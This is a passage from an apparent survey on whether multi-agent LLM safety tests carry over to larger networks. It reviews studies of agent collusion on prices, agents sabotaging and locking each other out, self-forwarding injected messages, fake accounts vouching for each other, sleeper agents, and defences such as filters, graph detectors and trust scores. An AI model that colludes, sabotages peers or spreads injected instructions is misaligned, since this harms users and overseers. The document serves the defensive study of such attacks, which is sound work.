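Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2. Their main experiment covered 260 combinations of model, task and structure, with one to four agents. In the independent structure, agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. In the centralised structure, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work, and in the decentralised structure, all the agents debate. The hybrid structure has an orchestrator and some direct links between the other agents.

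| Structure | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Trace-level error factor | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The trace-level factor is an estimate, based on the agents' transcripts, of the extra work coordination failures cause, and it doesn't count wrong results. The last column compares failure rates, calculated from the share of tasks solved. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and a single agent 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Kim, Gu and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, perhaps because they averaged it differently. By either calculation, multiplying a small network's failure rate by 17 would be a serious mistake.

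The comparison suggests that some form of checking helps, since the structure without any did worst. But it doesn't show that a central checker would work as well in a large network, where it would have to check hundreds of outputs instead of three.

The researchers also fitted a formula for the number of turns with n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The paper uses the formula to predict about 157 turns for ten agents. For 500 agents, the same formula gives about 120,000. But the formula is based on averages for the five structures, so the number of agents and the structure changed together. Three agents took an average of 11.4 turns when they worked independently and 26.1 when they debated. A formula that depends only on the number of agents can't represent this difference, and there is little reason to trust it at 500.

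In the separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the decentralised version of Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. The token budget may partly explain these peaks. In the main experiment, every system had the same total budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. Split evenly, that would give nine agents about 530 tokens each and 500 agents fewer than ten. Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents on a fixed budget, but a deployment that gives each agent its own budget wouldn't face this limit. A safety sweep should state whether its budget is per agent or for the whole network.

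### Simulated social networks

*OASIS* reaches much larger populations. Yang, Zhang and colleagues put the same 196 core users in every population, added as many as 100,000 generated users, and questioned only the core users, so they compared the same agents across sizes. When asked whether a writer should risk everything on a great novel, the core users gave more varied answers in the larger populations, and a GPT-4o-mini judge rated those answers more helpful. However, generated users follow core users with a set probability, so the core users also gained followers as the population grew.

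Another test measured how strongly comments disagreed with false posts that started with one like, one dislike or neither. With 100 agents, the starting vote made no visible difference. With 10,000, disagreement rose overall and was strongest in comments on the disliked posts. A test with only 100 agents would have missed the first vote's influence, which in this case worked against the false posts.

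The largest run had a million generated users and compared four true news stories with four invented versions. Users wrote more posts resembling the false stories than the true ones. This outcome is related to safety, but the researchers measured it at only one size, so we can't tell from it how N affects the outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that not all OASIS agents are active at once, and that not every action involves a model call. In this run, each user had a 1% chance of being active in each of 60 steps, so on average about 55% of them were never active. The run still took a week on 24 processors.

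*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) adds groups of colluding malicious agents to OASIS, whose standard version does not support them. Repeating that kind of attack at several population sizes would provide the safety comparison that the original sweep lacks.

### Anthropic's smaller groups

Apart from the game-building swarms, Anthropic's experiments mostly show what current models do at one size or within a narrow range.

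| Experiment | Agents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability search | 45, plus an arbiter | Security flaws found |
| Pricing | 3 to 8 | Collusion on prices |
| Scattered information | 4 | Correct group decisions |
| Unreliable source | 1, plus 4 scripted informants | Correct individual decisions |
| Conflicting goals | 3 | Sabotage or truce |

In the vulnerability search, 45 agents examined 15 open-source projects, coordinated on a forum and reviewed each other's findings. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. Roughly half of the swarm's findings were outside the core directories that the separate agents were restricted to, and within those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. The experiment shows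 that 45 agents can divide up a search without being told how, but it did not include a swarm of 5 or 15 for comparison.

Agents that share a model can also make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 out of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of the code. In a test with a shared job queue, agents flooded the system with automated requests, and in one run the queue accepted 117 of 2.4 million. If each agent sends requests at the same rate, the load grows in proportion to the number of agents while the capacity stays fixed. A small group could therefore stay below the limit and show no problem.

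In the pricing experiment, three to eight sellers with identical costs competed, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic does not break down the results by number of sellers. Every seller can see all the prices on the board at once, so price matching through the board might survive in a much larger market, but groups of three to eight are too small to tell.

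Anthropic tested how groups handle scattered information by giving four agents shared facts that favoured the wrong option and giving individual agents unique facts that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A sweep across network sizes would have to specify how many agents hold a decisive fact. If that number stays fixed as the group grows, those agents have to persuade a larger majority, whereas if their share stays fixed, the decisive facts come from more sources.

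In a related experiment, one agent made decisions based on reports from four scripted informants, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Adding honest informants would make a lie easier to detect by comparison, but it would also give the agent more reports to compare.

The most alarming behaviour came from groups of three. Each agent was told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. All the models soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, disabled each other's accounts, and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes. Across 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict usually either continued to the end or stopped only when one agent locked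 the others out. Anthropic counts a run as a truce only if all the agents agree. Among 30 agents, one holdout would prevent a truce, so the truce rate could fall as groups grow even if each agent were just as willing to compromise.

### Attacks on more than 50 agents

Few sweeps go above 50 agents and measure attack success or harmful output. Studies of ordinary tasks provide evidence that large networks struggle to coordinate, that extra agents eventually stop helping and that an orchestrator contains errors, but they don't show whether attacks become easier as networks grow. A network that loses or garbles messages may do its work badly but also pass on fewer hostile instructions.

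Some attack studies use well under 50 agents. The attack in *WebWeaver* was about as accurate with 20 agents as with five. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested instructions that spread through shared files among at most 12 agents, then added three simulated workplaces with 30 agents. The workplace tests also started with three infected files instead of one and ran for 60 steps instead of 20, and the researchers sensibly decline to compare the two sets directly.

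Gu and colleagues' altered picture spread among as many as a million agents, but no sceptical agents opposed it. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing how many attackers a large network can withstand. In its simulated financial market, agents exchange messages and trade for 30 days, while some promote an asset to sell it at an inflated price. A run counts as a collapse if the harmful message reaches at least 55% on the study's measure of spread and the market suffers a severe price distortion or shortage of liquidity.

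The researchers varied both the population and the share of harmful agents, and looked for the share at which half of the runs collapse. It fell from 4.7% with 100 agents to 2.2% with 2,000. The two simplest rules for extrapolation would both have failed:

| Rule applied to the result for 100 agents | Harmful agents needed among 2,000 |
|---|---|
| The number stays the same | 5 |
| The share stays the same | 94 |
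| Measured | 44 |

Across six network sizes, the critical share of harmful agents fell roughly as N^−0.22, where N is the number of agents. For 600 agents, this gives about 3.2%, or 19 harmful agents. Assuming a constant critical share would have overestimated the network's resistance by a factor of two, and assuming a constant critical number would have underestimated it by a factor of nine. When the number of attackers stayed fixed, the damage decreased as the population grew, even if total market liquidity did not grow.

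In De Marzo and colleagues' model of conformity, by contrast, the tipping point is the same share at every size. The market may explain the difference, because trades change the prices everyone sees, and those prices influence later trades. Making agents more conformist hardly changed the critical share in *WolfSociety*, but letting messages reach more agents lowered it. The trend with size also appeared with rule-based agents, hybrid agents and five alternative language models. This makes the trend more robust, but it also suggests that much of it comes from the market and the network, so the exponent could differ in another environment. Of three other forms of manipulation, two also had a sharp transition and one caused no collapse within the range tested.

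Magistrali and Shani (2026, *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*) stayed just below 50 agents but made their forecasts before running the attacks. Llama 3.1 8B agents decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert and were rewarded for matching a partner's choice. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. In groups of 12 without attackers, the researchers measured how agents responded depending on how many dismissals they remembered. They used these measurements to predict how often honest agents would dismiss the alert once some members always dismissed it.

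With two, four and five attackers among the 12, they predicted dismissal rates of 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0%, and the measured rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. The same measurements also predicted the response to attacks in groups of 24 and 48. The study's separate measure of whether a group is "captured" is harder to compare across sizes, because it requires at least 75% of the honest agents to choose dismissal for three rounds in a row. That threshold is five of six honest agents (83%) but 18 of 24 (exactly 75%).

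The success at 48 agents is partly due to the design. If N agents include k attackers and the honest ones dismiss the alert with probability m, the chance that an honest agent's next partner dismisses it is

φ = [(N − k − 1)m + k] / (N − 1)

When a quarter of the agents are attackers and m = 0.6, φ is 0.709 for 12 agents, 0.702 for 48 and 0.700 for 600. An agent's five memories therefore contain almost the same mix of choices at every size. A complete graph would be a harder test of the forecast, because each agent would read 11 messages per round in a group of 12 and 599 in a group of 600.

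## Testing networks whose members and links change

Magistrali and Shani could forecast the behaviour of 48 agents partly because the same agents took part from start to finish. But in many deployed networks, members or links can change in three ways, each of which violates a different assumption of a fixed-network test.

| What changes | Assumption that fails | What a test has to record |
|---|---|---|
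| Agents join and leave | The attacker share is constant, and content disappears only when an agent drops it | Arrivals, departures and what newcomers bring with them |
| Agents choose whom to contact | Links don't depend on what the agents are saying | Who read whom in each round |
| A program or model generates the topology for each task | One topology represents the system | The topologies generated for ordinary and hostile inputs |

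*PLATO* (2026), a study of open agent systems, also lists changes in the agents' own goals and abilities. If agents become more or less gullible during a test, the first and last rounds measure different things.

### Agents that join and leave

Take the model in which agents talk in random pairs and content spreads if the infection probability β is more than twice the recovery rate γ. Now suppose that each agent leaves with probability μ per round and that a newcomer without the content replaces it. A departure then removes the content just as a recovery does, so the infected share c follows

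dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − (γ + μ)c

and the content spreads only if β > 2(γ + μ).

In a hypothetical network with constant membership, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.15, content spreads because β is above the threshold of 0.30. If 6% of the agents leave each round, the threshold rises to 0.42 and the content dies out.

This protection depends on newcomers arriving without the content. If a share q of them already carry it, the equation gains a term μq and the content never disappears completely. The last column of the table uses q = 5%.

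| Agents leaving per round | Average stay | Long-run infected share, clean newcomers | Long-run infected share, 5% of newcomers infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | whole run | 25% | 25% |
| 2% | 50 rounds | 15% | 18% |
| 5% | 20 rounds | 0% | 11% |
| 6% | 17 rounds | 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 5 rounds | 0% | 6% |

Newcomers can also inherit content, because an agent that spawns a helper may give it a copy of its own memory. Such a helper is as likely to be infected as the agents already in the network. With 6% turnover, the content spreads again if more than a sixth of newcomers start with copied memory.

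A short live test could easily miss these effects of turnover. Starting from one infected agent, the average number infected after 15 rounds is 2.1 without turnover and 0.9 with 6% turnover, but results vary between runs by more than that difference. Measuring γ in single exchanges and reading μ from a log of arrivals and departures is more informative. On a fixed graph where each newcomer takes over the links of the agent it replaces, turnover changes the spread threshold in the same way, from β/γ > 1/λ to β/(γ + μ) > 1/λ.

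Turnover can also raise the attacker share. Suppose that 1% of the original agents and 1% of the newcomers are attackers, and that honest agents leave at 6% per round while attackers never leave. Attackers then make up about 7% of the network after 100 rounds, about 22% after 400 and about 46% after 1,000. In the earlier example based on the model by De Marzo and colleagues, stubborn agents tipped a large group at a 22% share. If a test of this network stopped after 15 rounds, the attacker share would have reached only about 2%.

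Even the failure rate per agent becomes ambiguous when agents join and leave. In a network of 600 with 6% turnover per round, about 540 agents join within 15 rounds, so about 1,140 take part in total. If 60 of them repeat a false claim, the failure rate is 10% when divided by the network's size but about 5% when divided by the number of participants.

### Content that outlives its authors

In the turnover model, content leaves with the agent that holds it. If agents also write it into shared memory or a public post, newcomers can pick it up long after the author has gone. To extend the illustration, suppose that each infected agent writes w posts per round, that a post stays visible for L rounds on average, and that each visible post infects κ agents per round while the content is still rare. The content then spreads if

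β/2 + κwL > γ + μ

Suppose each infected agent writes one post every ten rounds (w = 0.1), and each visible post infects one agent per 100 rounds (κ = 0.01). With 6% turnover, the content spreads only if posts stay visible for more than ten rounds. An infected agent holds the content for less than five rounds on average. If nobody ever deletes or buries a post, the time it stays visible (L) has no limit, and no rate of turnover can stop the spread.

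Network size matters here because it can change κ. On a board that every agent reads in full, each post has more readers in a larger network, so κ grows. If each agent instead reads a fixed number of posts from a feed, the additional posts compete for attention and κ may stay about the same. A six-agent test with a shared board is therefore weak evidence about a 600-agent platform. The test would be more informative if its agents saw posts through the same kind of feed as the platform's agents.

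A majority can preserve content without a written record. For example, De Marzo and colleagues' agents kept an opinion after the stubborn agents had left. Those agents had no memory, so replacing one with a fresh copy that reads the others' opinions before answering would be the same as an ordinary update. Replacing the whole group a few agents at a time might therefore leave the bad majority opinion in place.

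Yang and colleagues point out that removing the source of an attack does not restore a system once the effects have reached memories, files, credentials or spawned agents. To find out where malicious content survives, a researcher can interrupt an infected network and restart it under two conditions. In one set of runs, the researcher replaces all the agents with fresh copies but keeps the shared memory. In the other, the researcher keeps the agents but empties the shared memory. If the content returns in the first set, turnover among agents offers little protection.

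### Turnover on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum intended for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented there by 6 October. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 around the launch and later fell by more than 90%, while the number of new active agents dropped to a few tens per day. A turnover rate measured in the first weeks would therefore have been badly wrong by autumn.

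Researchers have to separate agents from people before using Moltbook data to predict how agents behave. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers the site's first 61 days, notes that Moltbook does not check whether an account is autonomous, directed by a human or operated by one. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell them apart by the timing of their posts. Most agents there run on OpenClaw, a framework that typically wakes an agent every four hours or more to look at the site. Regular gaps between posts suggest an agent following this schedule, and irregular gaps suggest a person giving instructions.

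Li's measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts, divided by their mean. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and counted as autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1 and counted as human-influenced, and 29.9% were in between. None of six widely publicised phenomena, including a supposed agent religion and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous account.

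A 44-hour shutdown provided a check on classifying accounts by their posting times, because owners had to re-authenticate their agents afterwards. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which fits the idea that people came back first. But Li also reports that the share of regular accounts rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and says this was because they needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before the humans did, which contradicts the first explanation. Content and ownership signals showed no association with timing either, so the classification has little independent support. Timing is also ambiguous, since a person can schedule a script to post every four hours and an agent can post irregularly because it only sometimes finds something to answer.

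With that caution, Li's data give a rough turnover rate. Of 629 accounts classed as autonomous in the first ten days, 474 posted nothing in the following days. Assuming agents checked the site six times a day, μ is about 0.02 per check if they had all been there for ten days, or 0.05 if they had been there for five. Some of the silent accounts may have belonged to owners who never re-authenticated them, and others may have kept reading without posting. A silent reader still counts as a member for the spread of hostile instructions, since it can obey what it reads.

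Human operators who run many agents also distort the attacker share. Li cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Four accounts, apparently under common control, wrote 32% of all comments in the early data, nearly all on a single day, and their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. These four were only 0.02% of users, so an attacker share based on the number of accounts would have left out nearly all of their influence.

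Moltbook also shows how much hostile material an open network can contain. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first 17 days. It labelled 18.28% as harmful, but most of these were in a "manipulative" category that the researchers say may be too broad. Explicitly malicious posts, such as attempts to steal credentials, made up 1.48% of all posts, and a security specialist reviewed posts in this category. An agent that reads 50 random posts would have a 53% chance of seeing at least one explicitly malicious post. The study measured exposure but not how many agents obeyed, so it provides no estimate of β.

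### Agents that choose their contacts

When agents choose their contacts, the order of their conversations affects where a claim can travel. A claim can travel from A to C through B if A talks to B before B talks to C, but not if B talks to C first. A map of all the contacts looks the same in both cases.

Such a map can also exaggerate the number of links. Suppose 600 agents meet one random partner per round for 15 rounds. Each ends up with about 15 contacts, so treating the map as a fixed network would give a spread threshold of β/γ = 1/15. The real threshold is still 2, as for any random pairing. Weighting each link by how often content could cross it gives the right threshold in this example, but still ignores the order of meetings.

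On Moltbook, a social network for agents, 85.9% of first contacts between two accounts occurred when one commented on a new post with fewer than ten upvotes, according to Li. Direct mentions accounted for 0.8%. The platform's feed therefore determined most of the links, which left agents less choice over their contacts. A small test that lets agents pick contacts from a directory would produce a different network.

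The links were also mostly one-way. Li found that accounts returned a comment about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% on human networks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reported 3.3% reciprocity over a longer period and found that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered. Repeated debate, which many small studies use, was rare there. A persuasion rate measured over ten rounds between the same few agents may be of little use for a network where most pairs interact through only one comment.

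Neither network includes everyone who was exposed. The 22,620 accounts in Li's comment network had each commented on posts by only about three others on average, but they may have read hundreds of posts. Reading a false claim or hostile instruction is enough to expose an account to it, and only the platform's logs could show which accounts read which posts.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) shows how difficult it is to extrapolate to a large, changing platform. The researchers tested self-propagating ideas on a small imitation of Moltbook, where six earlier agents had written the existing posts and no new ones appeared while the tested agent was active. They acknowledge that this agent often recognised the same names when it returned, so it may have seen little point in spreading the idea further. But they argue that ideas spread more easily in their setting than on Moltbook, and that their conclusion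 about Moltbook therefore holds. This is plausible for an idea that benefits from a narrow, tightly connected discussion. However, their point about familiar names suggests that the small setting could also make spreading harder, and without a test at a second size we can't tell which effect is stronger.

A better approach is to measure contact and susceptibility separately. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) first tests whether information can cross a boundary between agents, then gives agents a record of unsafe behaviour generated by a modified model to see whether they continue it or stop. The second test doesn't depend on the network, so its results can be combined with any log of which agents read which others' messages. The researchers warn that messages exchanged naturally may differ from the inserted ones in authority, format and content. Logs of the intended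 channels can also be incomplete, because the real network may differ from the designed one. In incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute that Anderson describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents communicated through a hidden message board and public code repositories.

### Attacks on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, woke every few minutes, and could post on a forum, send direct messages and trade. Their links and memories had formed through weeks of interaction before the tests began. A small test started from scratch would lack this history.

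The size of the platform was not the size of each test.

| Attack | Agents known to be involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Message that asks its reader to forward it | 6 | All six disclosed private data and passed it on |
| False accusation on the forum | 42 commenters | 299 comments, some with invented evidence |
| Fake accounts that vouch for each other | 3 fake accounts, an unstated number of targets | "Many" targets complied, some refused |
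| Request through an intermediary | 2 and the attacker | Private details reached the attacker |

The self-forwarding message reached all six agents in its test group by a path that the agents chose themselves. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit their action limits. If each agent had picked one of the other five with equal probability, the message would have reached all six without a repeat only about 4% of the time, so the path does not look random. The agents' forwarding rule would make a large difference in a larger network, since reaching 600 agents takes 599 forwards if they avoid repeats and about 4,200 if they pick at random.

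The message also might not get that far. None of the six agents refused to forward it, but by the same 95% limit that applies to clean tests, the refusal rate could still be as high as 39%. Each agent passed the message to one other, so a single refusal would end the chain, after nine forwards on average if the refusal rate were 10%. But the limits that finally stopped the message would take effect much later in a larger network. With six agents, the message returns to each one every six forwards and soon uses up that agent's allowance, while with 600 it would return only about once every 600 forwards.

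In the second test, the attacker got one agent to publish a false accusation against another and encouraged a few more to support it, without ever posting itself. Forty-two of about 100 agents joined the discussion, but they didn't necessarily all believe the claim. The agent that published it wrote 108 of the 299 comments, and at least one participant objected and received more downvotes than upvotes. The number of commenters is closer to a measure of reach than to a failure rate. It also depends on voting, which made the post more visible as it attracted attention. A fixed network has no such feedback between what agents say and who reads it.

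The fake accounts show most clearly why the attackers' share of an open network can mislead. Three accounts, which required only normal registration, contacted an agent about the same invented audit and named each other as independent confirmation. They made up less than 3% of the platform but 100% of the sources the agent consulted about the audit. This second kind of share may explain NetSafe's results. Adding honest agents to the platform would not have changed it unless the agent had asked one of them.

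Some agents resisted, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. According to Microsoft Research, new agents picked up these norms before they had faced an attack. Public posts can therefore keep agents cautious after the agents that wrote them leave, but they can also keep a false claim circulating.

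This evidence is preliminary because Microsoft Research doesn't report how far the success rate fell, and there was no comparison platform without the manifesto. Resistance also means that the order of tests matters. If the same attack runs first on a fresh group of six and then on a platform that has been discussing attacks for weeks, a lower success rate on the platform could come from experience rather than size. Running the attack on new and experienced groups of both sizes would separate the two effects.

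### Topologies generated for each task

Some systems build a new topology for every task. *G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of agents that have different roles and tools. It converts the task and each agent's description into lists of numbers, and adds the task to the network as an extra node linked to every agent. A neural network then starts from a simple chain and estimates a probability for each possible link, and a further step removes weak links. The researchers train the system on 40 or 80 questions by rewarding topologies that lead to correct answers. It used two of five agents for an easy programming task and created more links for harder tasks.

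In *AMAS*, Leong, Li and colleagues (2025) instead optimise a graph with 12 nodes, keep the four best versions, and choose between them using a language model fine-tuned to predict which will work best for a given question. The nodes are mostly reasoning steps, so the graph doesn't represent 12 independent agents. Leong and colleagues tested accuracy and speed but not safety, which their ethics statement leaves to later work.

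A researcher can attack all four AMAS graphs in turn, but can test only a sample of the topologies G-Designer allows. Although G-Designer's links can't form loops within a round, five agents can still be connected in 29,281 ways, and 20 agents in more than 10⁷⁰.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues ran one safety test, in which they gave one of five agents a malicious prompt. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.2% on exam questions and from 95.0% to 92.5% on school mathematics. The abstract mentions only the exam result. That 0.3-point loss is too small to interpret, because accuracy on the same questions rose by 0.7 points under attack in a version of the system without the task node.

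The researchers think that the system recognises the malicious agent from its description and removes its links. The results give this some support, because the attack lowered the mathematics score by 5.4 points without the component that reads the descriptions and by 2.5 points with it. But if the protection works this way, it might fail against an agent that has a normal description and turns hostile later, for example after reading a poisoned web page. Their runs with five to 20 agents measured only accuracy and token use, so they don't show whether the protection holds in larger groups.

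Other groups found G-Designer less robust. *OFA-MAS* (2026) reports that replacing a key role with a malicious one caused a 4.4% loss for G-Designer and a 2.2% loss for its own system. *Assemble Your Crew* (2025) introduces ARG-Designer, which adds agents and links one step at a time, and describes it as robust to an attack on one agent. *GoAgent* (2026) reports sharp losses for both ARG-Designer and G-Designer in a similar test, but little loss for its own method. Each paper reports good results for its own system, and the attacked role and the prompts may have differed between tests. The losses are therefore not comparable enough to rank the systems at five agents, and they are even weaker evidence for a ranking at 500.

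Larger attacker shares can have far worse effects. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), accuracy on exam questions fell from 84.3% to 13.7% when one of five agents was malicious in a system where one controller directs the others. With three malicious agents out of five, the accuracy of the automatically designed systems fell as low as 19.6%. Both results are below the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

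A generator can also make a system less safe without any malicious agent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, to improve a system's performance on ordinary programming tasks. After the search, the share of requests for harmful code that the system refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share it fulfilled rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The search optimised only for programming performance, so it did not penalise workflows that refused less. *MaMa* (2026) instead includes an automated attacker in the design process and reports significantly safer systems than those produced by existing design methods.

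A safety test of a system like G-Designer has to include attacks on the generator that produces its topologies. One step is to generate topologies for a few hundred typical tasks and attack each one. By the rule of three, 300 clean results would put an upper bound of about 1% on the share of unsafe cases, but only among tasks like those sampled. An attacker who can word the task, or write the description of an agent that joins, can influence the topology and may look for one of the rare unsafe cases. The test therefore also needs tasks and descriptions written to mislead the generator. They have to be tried at each network size, because the number of possible topologies grows so quickly that the unsafe ones at 20 agents may have no counterpart at five.

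## Checking whether a defence still works at scale

A defence can stop working as a network grows, even if the attack stays the same. What has to stay true depends on how the defence works:

| Defence | What has to stay true as the network grows |
|---|---|
| Filter on each message | Its error rate is low enough for the number of messages |
| Detector that reads the whole graph | Agents and links resemble those in its training data |
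| Trust or credibility scores | Agents keep one identity long enough to earn a score |
| Agents instructed to resist or repair | Enough agents resist, or the repair spreads faster than the attack |
| Limits on links | The number of links per agent stays the same |

### Filters and false alarms

A message filter is usually a language model that reads each message and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors are independent. For the last column, suppose also that a single flag is enough to cut an agent off.

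| Network | Messages per round | False alarms per round | Honest agents cut off per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents, complete graph | 30 | 0.03 | 0.5% |
| 600 agents, four outgoing links each | 2,400 | 2.4 | 0.4% |
| 600 agents, complete graph | 359,400 | 359 | 45% |

In the sparse network, an honest agent is no more likely to be removed than in the group of six, although an operator has to deal with 80 times as many alarms. In the complete graph, nearly half the honest agents would be removed after one round. If each agent sends everyone the same text, the filter can check it once, and the expected number of false alarms falls from 359 to 0.6. That doesn't work if the filter's decision also depends on who receives the message, for example because only some agents may see a password.

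To keep the complete graph at 0.03 false alarms per round, the filter could flag only one in 12 million harmless messages. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 36 million harmless test messages with none flagged.

How much an operator can trust an alarm depends on the share of agents that are attackers. Suppose all agents send equally many messages, attackers send only malicious ones, and the filter flags 90% of malicious messages and 0.1% of harmless ones. With one attacker among six agents, over 99% of alarms are correct. With one among 600, only 60% are. With 100 among 600, the figure is over 99% again. A small test with one attacker therefore overstates how reliable alarms would be in a large network with one attacker.

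In *DynaTrust*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger makes them attack. Isolating agents at the first failed check blocked 94.8% of attacks, but it also flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks, and the share of tasks completed fell from 85.4% to 66.5%. A small language model that judged each message on its own raised few false alarms but blocked less than 10% of attacks, probably because sleeper agents spread their attacks over several harmless-looking steps.

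Checking also takes time. *MAS-Shield* (2025) reports that in a test with six agents, some of them malicious, its defence added 25.6% to the running time and majority voting added 46.7%.

### Detectors that read the whole graph

A detector that has access to all the messages can detect patterns that no single message reveals. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns each round of conversation into a graph in which agents are nodes and their messages are links. A graph neural network combines a numerical representation of each agent's text with those of its neighbours, then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. The system cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

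The researchers trained a detector on conversations among eight agents and used it unchanged on larger networks. The table gives the share of agents that behaved wrongly or maliciously after three rounds.

| Agents | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |

The detector removed at least three quarters of the failures at every network size, with no clear decline as the network grew. This is some of the best evidence that a defence can carry over to a larger network. The poor result with 65 agents probably has little to do with size, since almost 10% of those agents were already wrong before they exchanged any messages.

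The paper doesn't give the number of attackers or runs in this test. Most of the percentages would fit five runs per size with 20% to 25% of the agents as attackers. If that was the setup, the test shows that the detector works with a constant share of attackers, but not whether it could find one attacker among 80 agents. Five runs would also be too few to reveal a moderate decline.

Wang and colleagues report how accurately the detector classified agents, often around 80%, but not its false-alarm rate. At that accuracy, it would misjudge about 120 of 600 agents each round. In one case, where attackers passed on instructions hidden in tool outputs, the defence raised the failure rate among Claude 3.5 Haiku agents from 17–26% to 24–29% across the four topologies. The detector had been trained on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents.

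The number of neighbours each agent has can also change with the size of the network. The training graphs contained between 20% and 100% of all possible links. At 20%, an agent has 1.4 neighbours on average in a network of eight and 120 in a network of 600. If each agent in the larger network has only a few links instead, its neighbourhood is much more like those in training, and the small test is a better guide.

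*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compares agents' internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it produces text) with a pattern typical of normal behaviour, then corrects the activations of suspicious agents instead of isolating them. The system completed 97% of tasks, against 83% for defences that isolate agents. The method needs access to every model's internals, which an open platform often won't have.

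The study reports F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97 with 8 to 80 agents. F1 combines the share of attackers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so it also depends on how many attackers there are. In a network of 600 agents, a detector that catches every attacker and wrongly flags 1% of honest agents scores 0.98 if there are 120 attackers, but 0.25 if there is one.

Other tests of this kind of defence are smaller. *SAIGuard* (2026) uses eight agents and three attack instances by default, as earlier studies did. The scalability test in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) has seven agents, three of them malicious. In the study's comparisons, each defence can flag at most three agents per round. That is enough to flag all three attackers in one round, but flagging 100 attackers among 600 agents would take at least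 34 rounds. *PropGuard* (2026) reports stable results as the numbers of agents and rounds increase. It inspects only small suspicious parts of the graph, so the amount of inspection may grow more slowly than the network.

### Scores that agents have to earn

Trust scores use an agent's past behaviour to decide how much its next contribution should count. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent at 0.5. After each question, a judge model rates the group's answer between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The new score is

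new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × rating)

where η is the learning rate. A coordinator gives more weight to agents with high scores. Most tests had five agents, three of which inserted subtle errors. On mathematical word problems, the scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5 agents with random links, and from 23% to 43% for Llama 3.2 agents in a chain.

Accuracy on another set of questions stayed at about 31% whether one, two, three or four of the five agents were hostile, which Ebrahimi and colleagues consider promising for larger teams. Under the update formula, however, learning seems to slow down as a team grows. An agent's score would halve after seven questions in a team of five, but only after 832 in a team of 600, assuming that contributions add up to 1, all agents contribute equally, η is 0.5, and every answer gets the lowest rating.

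The method also needs a good judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a 3-billion-parameter model as the judge cut Qwen's accuracy by 54%. The judge has to read the whole conversation. With more agents and links, the researchers sometimes had to compress the conversation, which can remove evidence the judge needs.

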